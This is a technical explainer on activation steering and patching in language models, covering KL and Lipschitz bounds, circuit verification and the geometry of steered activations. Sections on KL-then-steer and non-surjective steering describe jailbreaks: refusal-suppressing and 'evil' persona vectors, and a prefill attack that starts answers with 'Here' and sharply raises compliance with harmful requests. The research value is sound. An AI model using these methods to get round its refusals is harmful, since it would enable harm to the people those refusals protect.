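The last sum is the amount by which $g$ would change if it were a straight line. The divergence is therefore the gap between $g$ and its tangent, and it depends on how sharply $g$ curves between $z$ and $z'$. At any point on the way, the curvature equals the variance of $\Delta_i$ for a token drawn from the probabilities at that point. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and the squared range of the $\Delta_i$ is at most $2\|\Delta\|^2$, so the curvature never exceeds $\tfrac12\|\Delta\|^2$.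 The gap is at most half the largest curvature, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P') \le \tfrac14 \|\Delta\|^2$$

In the toy model with "Paris" and "Rome", one edit changed the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. If the edit only lowered the "Paris" logit by 1.8, the bound is 0.81, while the true divergence is 0.23. The bound can be much looser. Raising every logit by 0.01 leaves the probabilities unchanged, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\|\Delta\|^2$ is 10 and the bound is 2.5.

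The second step is to bound the change in the logits by the strength $\alpha$. Let $a = \|Jv\|$ be the rate at which the logits change when steering begins, and let $L$ limit how quickly that rate can change as $\alpha$ grows. A car that starts at speed $a$ and accelerates by at most $L$ covers at most $a\alpha + \tfrac12 L\alpha^2$ in time $\alpha$. The same reasoning applies to the logits, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P') \le \tfrac14\left(a\alpha + \tfrac12 L\alpha^2\right)^2$$

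Setting the right-hand side equal to the limit $\delta$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives the largest safe strength:

$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{\sqrt{a^2 + 4L\sqrt{\delta}} - a}{L}$$

With $a = 1$, $L = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the strength is about 0.062. Ignoring curvature would give 0.063, so curvature hardly matters here. Increasing it a hundredfold would nearly halve the strength. Azizi and colleagues get almost the same answer with a longer calculation, in which they expand the square, drop its last term, solve the resulting cubic equation and shrink the solution slightly to make up for the dropped term.

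### Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy

Azizi and colleagues used the method to shorten the reasoning that models write before an answer. They took 50 problems, each with the model's own wordy solution and a terse one by GPT-4o, and averaged the differences between the activations at the last token. During generation they added the resulting vector at every token. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens and the accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, without and with steering:

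| Model | MATH-500: tokens | MATH-500: accuracy | GSM8K: tokens | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,984 → 1,543 | 88.8% → 89.0% | 1,080 → 536 | 88.6% → 88.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3,554 → 2,353 | 89.2% → 89.2% | 2,610 → 850 | 89.1% → 89.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 4,508 → 2,222 | 93.8% → 94.2% | 1,530 → 830 | 96.5% → 96.4% |

Steering shortened the reasoning by 34% to 67% and changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, a difference of two questions on MATH-500. A prompt asking for very brief steps shortened the reasoning less, leaving the Qwen model at 1,852 tokens on MATH-500.

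The 50 problems came from the same benchmarks, but this overlap explains little of the result, because a vector built from GSM8K problems also shortened the Qwen model's reasoning on MATH-500, to 1,631 tokens with 88.8% accuracy.

### Does the KL limit hold?

The formula is correct for a single activation whose $a$ and $L$ are known. Azizi and colleagues estimate both from 50 calibration activations, using the median for $a$ and the 95th percentile for $L$. About half of the calibration activations are therefore more sensitive than the chosen $a$. Suppose the median is 1 and a steered activation has an $a$ of 2. At a strength of 0.062, its bound is 0.0039, about four times the limit of 0.001. The true divergence may still be below the limit, because the bound is loose, but the formula no longer guarantees it.

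The definition of $L$ is also circular, because $L$ is the largest curvature between 0 and the chosen strength, and choosing the strength requires $L$. One could avoid this by bounding the curvature over a fixed range, such as 0 to 0.1, and checking that the resulting strength falls within that range. Azizi and colleagues instead measure the curvature only at the starting activation, so they would miss higher curvature at larger strengths.

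A larger problem is that the proof covers an edit to only one token's activation, while the experiments steer every token's activation. The model's hundredth token therefore depends on its own steered activation and, through attention, on the steered activations of the 99 tokens before it. Neither $a$ nor $L$ accounts for the effect of those earlier activations.

The paper's appendix lists strengths of 0.275 for the Qwen model, 0.46 for the Llama model and 0.50 for QwQ-32B. Even with no curvature, a limit of 0.001 allows these strengths only if $a$ is at most 0.23, 0.14 and 0.13, respectively. The paper doesn't report $a$ or $L$, so readers can't confirm that the strengths are within the limit.

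The steering strengths may exceed the formula's limit. If they stayed within it, steering a token's activation would change that token's logits by a vector of length at most 0.063, which would shift the odds between any two next tokens by at most about 9%. That seems too little to remove 61% of the Qwen model's reasoning, unless much of the effect comes from attention to earlier steered tokens.

Azizi and colleagues point out that the Qwen model's accuracy begins to fall near 0.275, the steering strength their formula selects. This suggests the setting is sensible, but it doesn't show that the divergence stays below 0.001. Measuring the divergence during steered generation would test whether it does.

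### A small limit per token adds up

Even a limit that held at every token would allow a large change over a whole answer. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between two distributions over texts of $T$ tokens is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, P'(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and the average runs over texts written by the unedited model. With a limit of 0.001 per token, 1,000 tokens allow a total of 1.

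Pinsker's inequality implies that if the divergence is $D$, the probability of any event changes by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. That is 2.2 percentage points for a single token with a divergence of 0.001, and 71 points for a total divergence of 1. The unedited models in these experiments averaged between 3,554 and 4,508 tokens on MATH-500, so a divergence of 0.001 per token could add up to about 3.6 to 4.5. The bound is then more than 100 points, which places no limit on how much the probability can change.

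For shortening answers, this looseness is necessary. Suppose the unedited model writes more than 2,500 tokens 90% of the time, and the steered model does so 10% of the time. The divergence between their answers must then be at least

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76$$

Spread over 4,000 tokens, that is only 0.00044 per token. A long-winded model can therefore become terse without exceeding the per-token limit, and other changes in character could stay within the limit in the same way.

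Limiting a 1,000-token answer to a total of 0.001 would require a limit of one millionth per token. The permitted strength is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, so it would have to be about 32 times smaller than with a limit of 0.001 per token, and steering would probably no longer be useful.

### Training a model to tolerate steering

Azizi and colleagues fit the strength to the model. A year earlier, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, had tried the reverse and trained a model to tolerate steering. Their method, KL-then-steer, repeats the following steps:

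1. Pick an unwanted concept, such as crime or anger, and build a steering vector from 5 to 10 pairs of sentences about it and about harmless concepts.
2. Multiply the vector by a random strength, positive or negative, and add it to the activations while the model reads ordinary questions.
3. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the KL divergence between its steered predictions and the original model's unsteered ones.

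In some training steps they add no vector, which helps the model keep its normal abilities.

Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on jailbreaks after this training, even though the training rewards the model for ignoring the vectors. They attribute this to the training questions, which look nothing like jailbreaks. The method therefore depends on the model not generalising its tolerance of the vectors to unusual prompts.

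They tested it on Llama-2-7B-chat with a vector for refusing harmful requests. The table gives the success rates of jailbreak prompts and of attacks in which the attacker writes the harmful opening of the model's answer. MT-Bench scores helpfulness out of 10.

| Model | Strength (size) | Jailbreak prompts | Prewritten openings | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
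| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At a strength of 0.5, the training prevented most of the loss in helpfulness. At 0.75, it prevented only about a quarter.

Stickland and colleagues' headline result is a 44% reduction in successful jailbreaks from combining the method with ordinary safety fine-tuning. But in their main table, the success rate falls from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of about a third. Fine-tuning alone lowered it to 14.3%.

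The same trained model also tolerated a vector against sycophancy that was not used in its training. With the vector applied at the same strength to both models, the trained model agreed with users' wrong suggestions less often than the original model and answered more questions correctly.

Stickland and colleagues also tried steering the original model, without retraining it, only when a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, flagged the prompt. This worked about as well as KL-then-steer without a classifier. Later methods have tended to leave the weights unchanged. Conditional steering uses a switch, and Azizi and colleagues use a formula. KL-then-steer offers no guarantee, because its training reduces the average divergence over sampled questions and vectors, and the output for a particular prompt can still change a lot.

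### Lipschitz bounds

A guarantee for every prompt needs a constant that holds at every activation. A function $f$ has a Lipschitz bound $K$ if

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le K\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y$$

Let $f$ be the part of the network from the edited activation to the logits, and let $K$ be its Lipschitz constant. An edit that moves the activation by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the logits by at most $K\varepsilon$, and the KL divergence between the original and edited output distributions is at most $\tfrac14 K^2\varepsilon^2$. If $K$ were 10, any edit of length 0.0063 or less would keep the divergence below 0.001.

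Some functions have no such constant. The slope of $e^x$, for instance, grows without limit. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the standard form of attention has none either. A small case shows why. Let three tokens have the one-number activations $-s$, $x$ and $s$, and let the middle token attend to each token in proportion to $e^{x x_j}$, where $x_j$ is that token's activation. At $x = 0$, it attends equally to all three, and its output is their average, 0. Raising $x$ slightly shifts attention towards $s$, and the further apart the outer tokens are, the faster the output moves. Its rate of change at $x = 0$ is

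$$\frac{2s^2 + 1}{3}$$

which is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. Since $s$ can be as large as one likes, no constant covers every case.

Kim and colleagues note that limiting the size of the inputs restores a Lipschitz constant. The normalisation in current models does limit their size, but it has a similar problem because it amplifies changes to short vectors. RMSNorm gives practically the same output for $(3, 4, 0)$ and $(0.003, 0.004, 0)$, so adding 0.001 to a coordinate of the second changes the output about as much as adding 1 to the same coordinate of the first.

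Long prompts raise the constant too. For activations of limited magnitude, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that the constant grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens, so a prompt 100 times longer may have a constant 10 times larger. This is a worst case; if all the tokens have identical activations, the local rate of change is 1 regardless of the number of tokens. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that attention has usable bounds only within a limited distance of a given input.

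### Why the bounds grow with depth

The usual way to bound how fast a whole network's output can change is to multiply the bounds of its layers. Even if a transformer layer's output changes no faster than its input, adding that output to the residual stream can double the rate of change, so 40 such layers have a bound of $2^{40}$, about a trillion. An edit could grow that much only if every layer stretched it in the same direction, which real layers rarely do, but the bound has to cover that case.

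Local bounds only reduce the problem. A layer's local bound holds only within some region, and that region must include every activation that the earlier layers could produce after the edit. A loose bound on an early layer therefore enlarges the regions for later layers, which tends to loosen their bounds too. The number $a$ in the KL formula avoids this problem because it measures how much the remaining layers together stretch the steering vector, but it measures this at only one activation.

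Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to build the bound into the model. They removed normalisation, rescaled attention, replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, and throughout training limited how much each weight matrix could stretch a vector. A three-layer model trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next token with a Lipschitz bound below 2.

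Larger models did much worse. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required loosening the limits on the weights until the bound reached $10^{264}$. Under the KL formula, edits would then have to be shorter than about $10^{-265}$, far below the rounding error in the activations.

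Newhouse and colleagues don't think the model is really that sensitive. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation entry was 160, while the ordinary model's was 148,480. Their bounds also cover every possible input, and a bound around one prompt could be much smaller. Still, these bounds illustrate how quickly multiplying worst cases can make a true guarantee too loose to be useful.

### Proving a bound for every patch in a range

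A more precise approach is to use a neural network verifier, which takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that every input in the range meets the condition. It typically calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's values, and splits the problem into cases when these bounds are too loose. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) used a verifier to obtain guarantees about activation patching.

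Their question is whether a circuit, the small set of components said to account for a behaviour, still gives the right output when everything outside it changes. Let $f$ be the full network and $f_C$ the same network with only the circuit $C$ computing normally. The components outside it, $\bar C$, receive patched values $\beta$. For a reference input $x$, a range of inputs $Z$ and a tolerance $\tau$, the circuit is patching-robust if

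$$\|f_C(x \mid \bar C = \beta) - f(x)\| \le \tau \quad \text{for every } \beta \in \mathcal{H}_{\bar C}(Z)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_{\bar C}(Z)$ contains every combination of values that the outside components take together on some input in $Z$. When there are several reference inputs, the condition must hold for each.

Suppose the circuit contributes 1 to the output and a single outside neuron contributes a tenth of its value $n$. On the reference image $n$ is 3, so the output is 1.3. On slightly altered images $n$ ranges from 2 to 5, so patching in a value from that range can change the output by up to 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.15, the circuit is not robust, but a researcher who patched in only the average value, say 3.5, would see a change of 0.05 and accept it. Setting the neuron to zero changes the output by 0.3, so a researcher with a tolerance of 0.25 would reject the circuit even though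 it is robust at that tolerance.

Verifiers normally examine one network with one input, so Hadad and colleagues join two copies of the network into a larger one. The first copy runs in full on an input $z$, which can be anywhere in $Z$. The second takes the fixed input $x$ and computes only the circuit, using the first copy's values for all other components. A standard verifier can then check whether the second copy's output stays within $\tau$ of $f(x)$ for every $z$ in $Z$.

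To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and go through its components one at a time, removing each one if the verifier can prove that the rest is still robust. For comparison, they ran the same search with a single test in place of the proof, setting the outside components either to zero or to their averages. The table shows how many of the resulting circuits were robust over the full range, along with the average size of the proven circuits and the time needed to find one:

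| Network | Components | Robust: zero patching | Robust: average patching | Size of proven circuit | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 57% | 63% | 5.4 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 58% | 56% | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 38% | 41% | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46% | 33% | 65.6 | 90 minutes |

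The usual tests found circuits in under a second, but around half of those circuits failed somewhere in the range. The proven circuits are all robust by construction, and they are about as small.

The percentages leave out cases where the verifier ran out of time. These made up 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases, so the true figure for zero patching there could be between 32% and 63%.

A related experiment altered the circuit's own input and kept the components outside it at zero. Circuits chosen by testing a few sample images stayed within tolerance across the whole range of altered images in only 10% to 47% of cases. Proven circuits again did so every time, though they had a few more components.

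The guarantee depends on the range of images it covers. On MNIST, the altered images differed from the original by at most 0.01 per pixel. With a limit of 0.05, only about 1% of the circuits found by the usual tests were robust, and the proven circuits grew from 17 neurons to 23. The guarantee also covers only neuron values that images in the range can produce, so it wouldn't have ruled out the toy circuit described earlier, whose excluded neurons mattered only at extreme values.

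On the three classification tasks, the verifier checked only the logit of the correct class, so the logits of the wrong classes could move by any amount. On traffic signs, the correct class's logit could itself move by up to 2, enough to change the odds between two classes by a factor of about seven. A certified circuit may therefore still give a different answer from the full network.

The same pairing could in principle certify a steering vector, with one copy steered at any strength in a range and the other unsteered. The main obstacle is size, since the largest network here has 72 components, while even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and far more neurons.

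## Activations the model never produces by itself

Hadad and colleagues' proofs about patched circuits cover only the neuron values that some input in the chosen range can produce. Steering may fall outside this coverage, because adding a vector to a natural activation can create an activation that no input produces. The later layers never received such activations during training, so adding even a small vector can have effects that nobody would predict from how the model behaves on ordinary text.

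### Why no prompt produces a steered activation

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether any prompt could give a model the same activations as steering does. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. Its natural activations at a given layer are therefore separate points in a continuous space. Steering moves one of these points by a vector, and the result is extremely unlikely to land exactly on another.

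To state this precisely, let $r_i(s)$ be the activation at token $i$ of prompt $s$, and let $v$ be a steering vector computed in the usual way, as a difference between two averages. The proof sets the steering strength to 1. For any two different prompts $s$ and $s'$ and any positions $i$ and $k$,

$$P\big(r_i(s) + v = r_k(s')\big) = 0$$

where the probability is over the random weights with which training begins. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair coincides is also zero.

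The proof studies the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights $\Theta$:

$$g(\Theta) = \|r_k(s') - r_i(s) - v\|^2$$

This function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. For example, $\theta^2 - 1$ is zero only at 1 and −1, and a number drawn from a normal distribution has probability zero of being exactly either value. The proof therefore needs only one setting of the weights at which $g$ is not zero.

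When the two prompts have the same length but end in different tokens, Mishra and colleagues set every weight to zero except the starting vectors of those two tokens, $e_1$ and $e_2$, which they make perpendicular. Each activation is then the starting vector of its token, so a match would require $v = e_2 - e_1$. That could happen only if every text in one group used to build $v$ ended in the first token and every text in the other group ended in the second. They assume that the texts vary enough to rule this out, and they handle the remaining cases with similar constructions. Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown that a finite amount of training preserves this kind of property, so the argument extends from random weights to trained models.

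One can choose a vector that exactly reproduces another prompt's activation, as activation patching does. A further theorem shows that the activations at the next token will almost surely still differ.

The theorem applies to a push of any length. Even a vector of length 0.000000001 moves the activation off the set of reachable points, though its effect would be unnoticeable. Leaving that set is therefore not a sign of danger by itself. How close steered activations lie to natural ones is a more useful question, but Mishra and colleagues leave it open. They also leave open what happens when a computer rounds activations. Rounding makes exact matches possible in principle, though they found none in a model rounded to 4 bits.

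### Searching for the missing prompts

The experiments used three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. One steering vector suppressed refusal and another induced an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each. Mishra and colleagues searched for matching prompts with an algorithm that tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one reproduces the activation, then fixes that token and moves to the next position. The algorithm recovered every original prompt from unsteered activations but failed at the first token on steered activations, for all models and prompts.

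They then let the algorithm choose the nearest token instead of requiring an exact match. It usually rebuilt the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, and the models answered the rebuilt prompt normally. Steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them close to those of another prompt of the same length. The search doesn't cover prompts of other lengths.

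Longer prompts did not reproduce the steered activations any better. The experimenters put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often complied, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples at all. Prompting and steering seem to overcome refusal through different internal mechanisms.

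Different activations can lead to the same text, so Mishra and colleagues' result doesn't support their occasional stronger claim that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour. In their own tests, a simple attack that makes the model begin its answer with "Here" raised Llama-3-8B's compliance on 572 harmful requests from 3.8% to 92.8%, close to the 99.0% that steering achieved.

They also warn that a successful steering attack doesn't prove that ordinary users could do the same through prompts. Tests on a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist internal perturbations support this better than the theorem does. The model never complied under the "Here" attack, but it complied 91% of the time when steered.

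### When an unnatural activation does harm

Many common interventions produce unnatural activations, meaning ones the model never produces by itself. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both natural. Patching the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that repeated patching of this kind eventually produces activations outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also found that three widely used methods, including adding a difference of averages, all shifted activations away from the natural distribution.

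Some of this divergence is harmless. If the next layer depends only on the sum of two coordinates, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 does not change its output, however unusual the resulting activation is. Grant and colleagues call the set of changes that leave a later computation's output the same that computation's behavioural null-space. A change outside this space may activate a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

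They construct a small network to show how. An activation $h$ has four numbers and feeds three neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} n_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\ n_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\ n_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)\end{aligned}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network classifies an input as A if the three neurons add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations, which average $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ for A and $(0, 0, 1, 0.5)$ for B, so the steering vector from B to A is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

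| Activation | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering works on both B activations, but it works on the first only through the third neuron, which no natural activation switches on. An experimenter who looked only at the classification would conclude that the vector had used the network's normal mechanism.

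The third neuron can also cause problems that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, it contributes to the score of a third class, C, as does a number $c$ that represents the context. On natural activations, the network outputs C only if $c$ exceeds a threshold of at least 1.25. On the first steered activation, the threshold is 0.75. Tests in contexts where $c$ is small would miss this difference. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and note that ruling it out would require testing every context.

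Moving the steered activation to the nearest point between the natural A activations silences the third neuron, but the network no longer classifies the result as A. For both B inputs, that point is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, and its total is 0. It is also the average of the two natural A activations, so a region limit that allows every point between natural activations would not guarantee normal behaviour.

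### Training interventions to stay close

Grant and colleagues propose reducing divergence while searching for the directions to patch. They start from distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which directions in activation space carry a chosen variable. DAS patches along candidate directions and adjusts them until the output changes as intended, even if the patched activation is unnatural.

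They add a second objective. For each patched activation $\hat h$, they take natural activations from inputs that already have the values the patch should produce, and average them to get a target $h^*$. The added loss is

$$\tfrac12\|\hat h - h^*\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h^*)$$

which is lowest when the patched activation equals the target. A weight controls how much this loss counts compared with getting the right output. The network's own weights stay fixed.

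In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small weights on the loss reduced divergence without lowering the success rate of the patches. In a simulated task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained only on a version of the loss restricted to the relevant directions, without the output objective. They measured divergence as how far the patched activations would have to move to match the natural distribution. It fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while the success rate stayed above 99%. The directions also worked better on classes left out of training, and across runs, greater divergence predicted worse results on those classes.

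The loss penalizes both harmless and harmful divergence, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell them apart. It also uses an average as its target, which can be a poor target, as with the two A activations. The method should therefore work best when activations with the same values form a single cluster.

### Patching through an unused pathway

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a related problem with patching along a single direction, which copies only the part of the activation that lies along that direction.

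The problem needs only two dimensions. Suppose the first number of an activation is 1 for a text about the Eiffel Tower and −1 for one about the Colosseum, but later layers ignore it. The second number is 0 for both texts, but each unit of it would raise the "Paris" logit by 4 relative to "Rome". The model gets its answer from other components, so this activation plays no part in it. Now patch from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$:

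$$h' = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The second number becomes 1, which never happens on natural text, and the logit gap moves from −1.8 to 2.2. By the recovery score, the patch is a complete success. But patching either number alone, or the whole activation, would have done nothing. Patching along the diagonal works because it uses information in the first number, which later layers ignore, to change the second, which affects the output but normally never varies.

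Transformers have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so changes in at least three quarters of the neuron space's dimensions have no effect on what it writes. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first in indirect object identification, the sentence-completion task with Mary and John. They looked in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and in the residual stream at the same layer. A reduction of 100% would erase the model's average preference for the right name:

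| What they patched | Reduction in logit gap | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the comparison treats as ignored | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than patching the whole MLP, but most of that effect vanished when the part of the direction that cannot influence the output was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect after the same test. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion because the patch itself creates a pathway that seems to show how the model normally works.

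### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these pathways as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations.

Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output is also $x$. The third number obviously carries the signal. Patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. The illusion test removes from the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ the part that the output ignores, which leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8, a fifth of the original change, so under the test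 the direction that obviously carries the signal would count as an illusion.

This result depends on not rescaling the vector to length 1, which the formula for patching along a direction requires. Rescaling $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to that length gives a patched activation of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5, so the obvious direction passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make their case stronger, but it removes the counterexample. The toy network is a poor test case anyway, since the illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)$ also passes, because the same vector remains after the removal.

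Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They also point out that halving a logit gap may not matter, since a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves it too. However, the average gap in this task was about 3.5, which corresponds to odds of 33 to 1, and reducing the gap by 46.7% leaves odds of between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a task, and three effects of this size would together reverse the answer. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues reasonably doubt that such a direction would work for any other pair.

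The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same mathematics. Another description is that the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible but find it implausible, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. Under either description, limiting a patch to one direction doesn't prevent it from changing the output through a route that ordinary text never uses. Comparing it with a patch of the whole component is an easy way to detect this.

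### One direction, several behaviours

Limits on steering often specify a direction and a maximum strength. This makes sense if a stronger push produces more of the same behaviour, but a stronger push can also produce a different behaviour. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector for four tasks, such as making answers sound negative, with a different strength for each task. Adding vectors also need not combine their behaviours, since the sum of another pair of his vectors produces a behaviour unrelated to either one's.

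A few ReLU neurons are enough to make a response depend on strength in this way. Suppose the steering strength is $\alpha$ and three neurons contribute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 3)$$

The total is zero up to a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and is zero again from 3 onwards. Someone who tested the vector only at a strength of 4 and then allowed everything up to 4 would miss the response at 2. A test at the maximum strength therefore does not establish how weaker pushes behave, so each strength in use needs its own test.

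Combinations are harder to cover. Ten approved vectors can form 1,013 different sums of two or more, even if each vector's strength is fixed. Limiting the total distance doesn't help, because it bounds the length of the sum but not its effect. Effects are still additive and proportional to strength when edits are small enough for the Jacobian to describe them, but useful steering may require larger edits.

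One objection is that Hewitt searched for these vectors, whereas most steering vectors are differences between average activations. He answers that an average of activations is odd too, that trained vectors often steer better, and that anyone who wants to exclude his examples should define "natural" precisely. His argument is a fair challenge to the general hypothesis, but it doesn't show how often ordinary vectors behave this way. Zhang's refusal vectors, for example, had a steadily rising effect.

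Hewitt also accepts that linear methods work surprisingly well, since adding vectors steers models and linear probes detect many concepts. But he objects to treating linearity as a fact about every feature. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) gives some idea of when linearity holds. Steering worked better when the activation differences from individual training examples pointed the same way, and when the positive and negative examples formed well-separated groups. Both properties are easy to measure before steering, although neither would reveal a change of behaviour at an untested strength.

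### Steering along a curve

If natural activations lie along a curve, steering could follow it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations over questions with the same correct answer. The seven averages form a loop in the order of the days. A smooth curve through them is a simple manifold, a space that may bend but looks flat close up.

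Suppose the activations for the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where there are no natural activations. Following the circle between the same two points leads through Tuesday and Wednesday.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the choice of route as a choice of how to measure distance. If $\rho(h)$ is the density of natural activations near $h$, moving a short distance there costs that distance multiplied by

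$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{a\rho(h) + b}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. Suppose the multiplier is 1 on the circle and 10 elsewhere. The straight line from Monday to Thursday has length 1.95 and costs about 19.5, while the arc has length 2.69 and costs 2.69. Ordinary steering corresponds to a multiplier of 1 everywhere, which makes the straight line cheapest. In the experiments, they didn't search for the cheapest route but simply moved along the fitted curve.

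Researchers replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path, either curved or straight, and recorded the predictions. Along the curve, probability moved from one day to the next in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows that the straight path from Monday to Friday also produces words that are not days.

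To measure how natural the predictions were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, through the model's unsteered predictions. For each point on a route, they measured the distance from the steered predictions $p$ to the nearest predictions $q$ on that curve:

$$-\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

This is zero when the two are identical. The table gives the cumulative distance along a route, averaged over pairs of start and end points:

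| Task | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve was better by a factor of 2.8 on average. A reverse search looked for activations that would make the predictions follow their natural curve. The paths it found matched the activation curve better than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for days and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. The search covered only 32 of the directions in which natural activations vary most, which probably made some agreement likely from the start.

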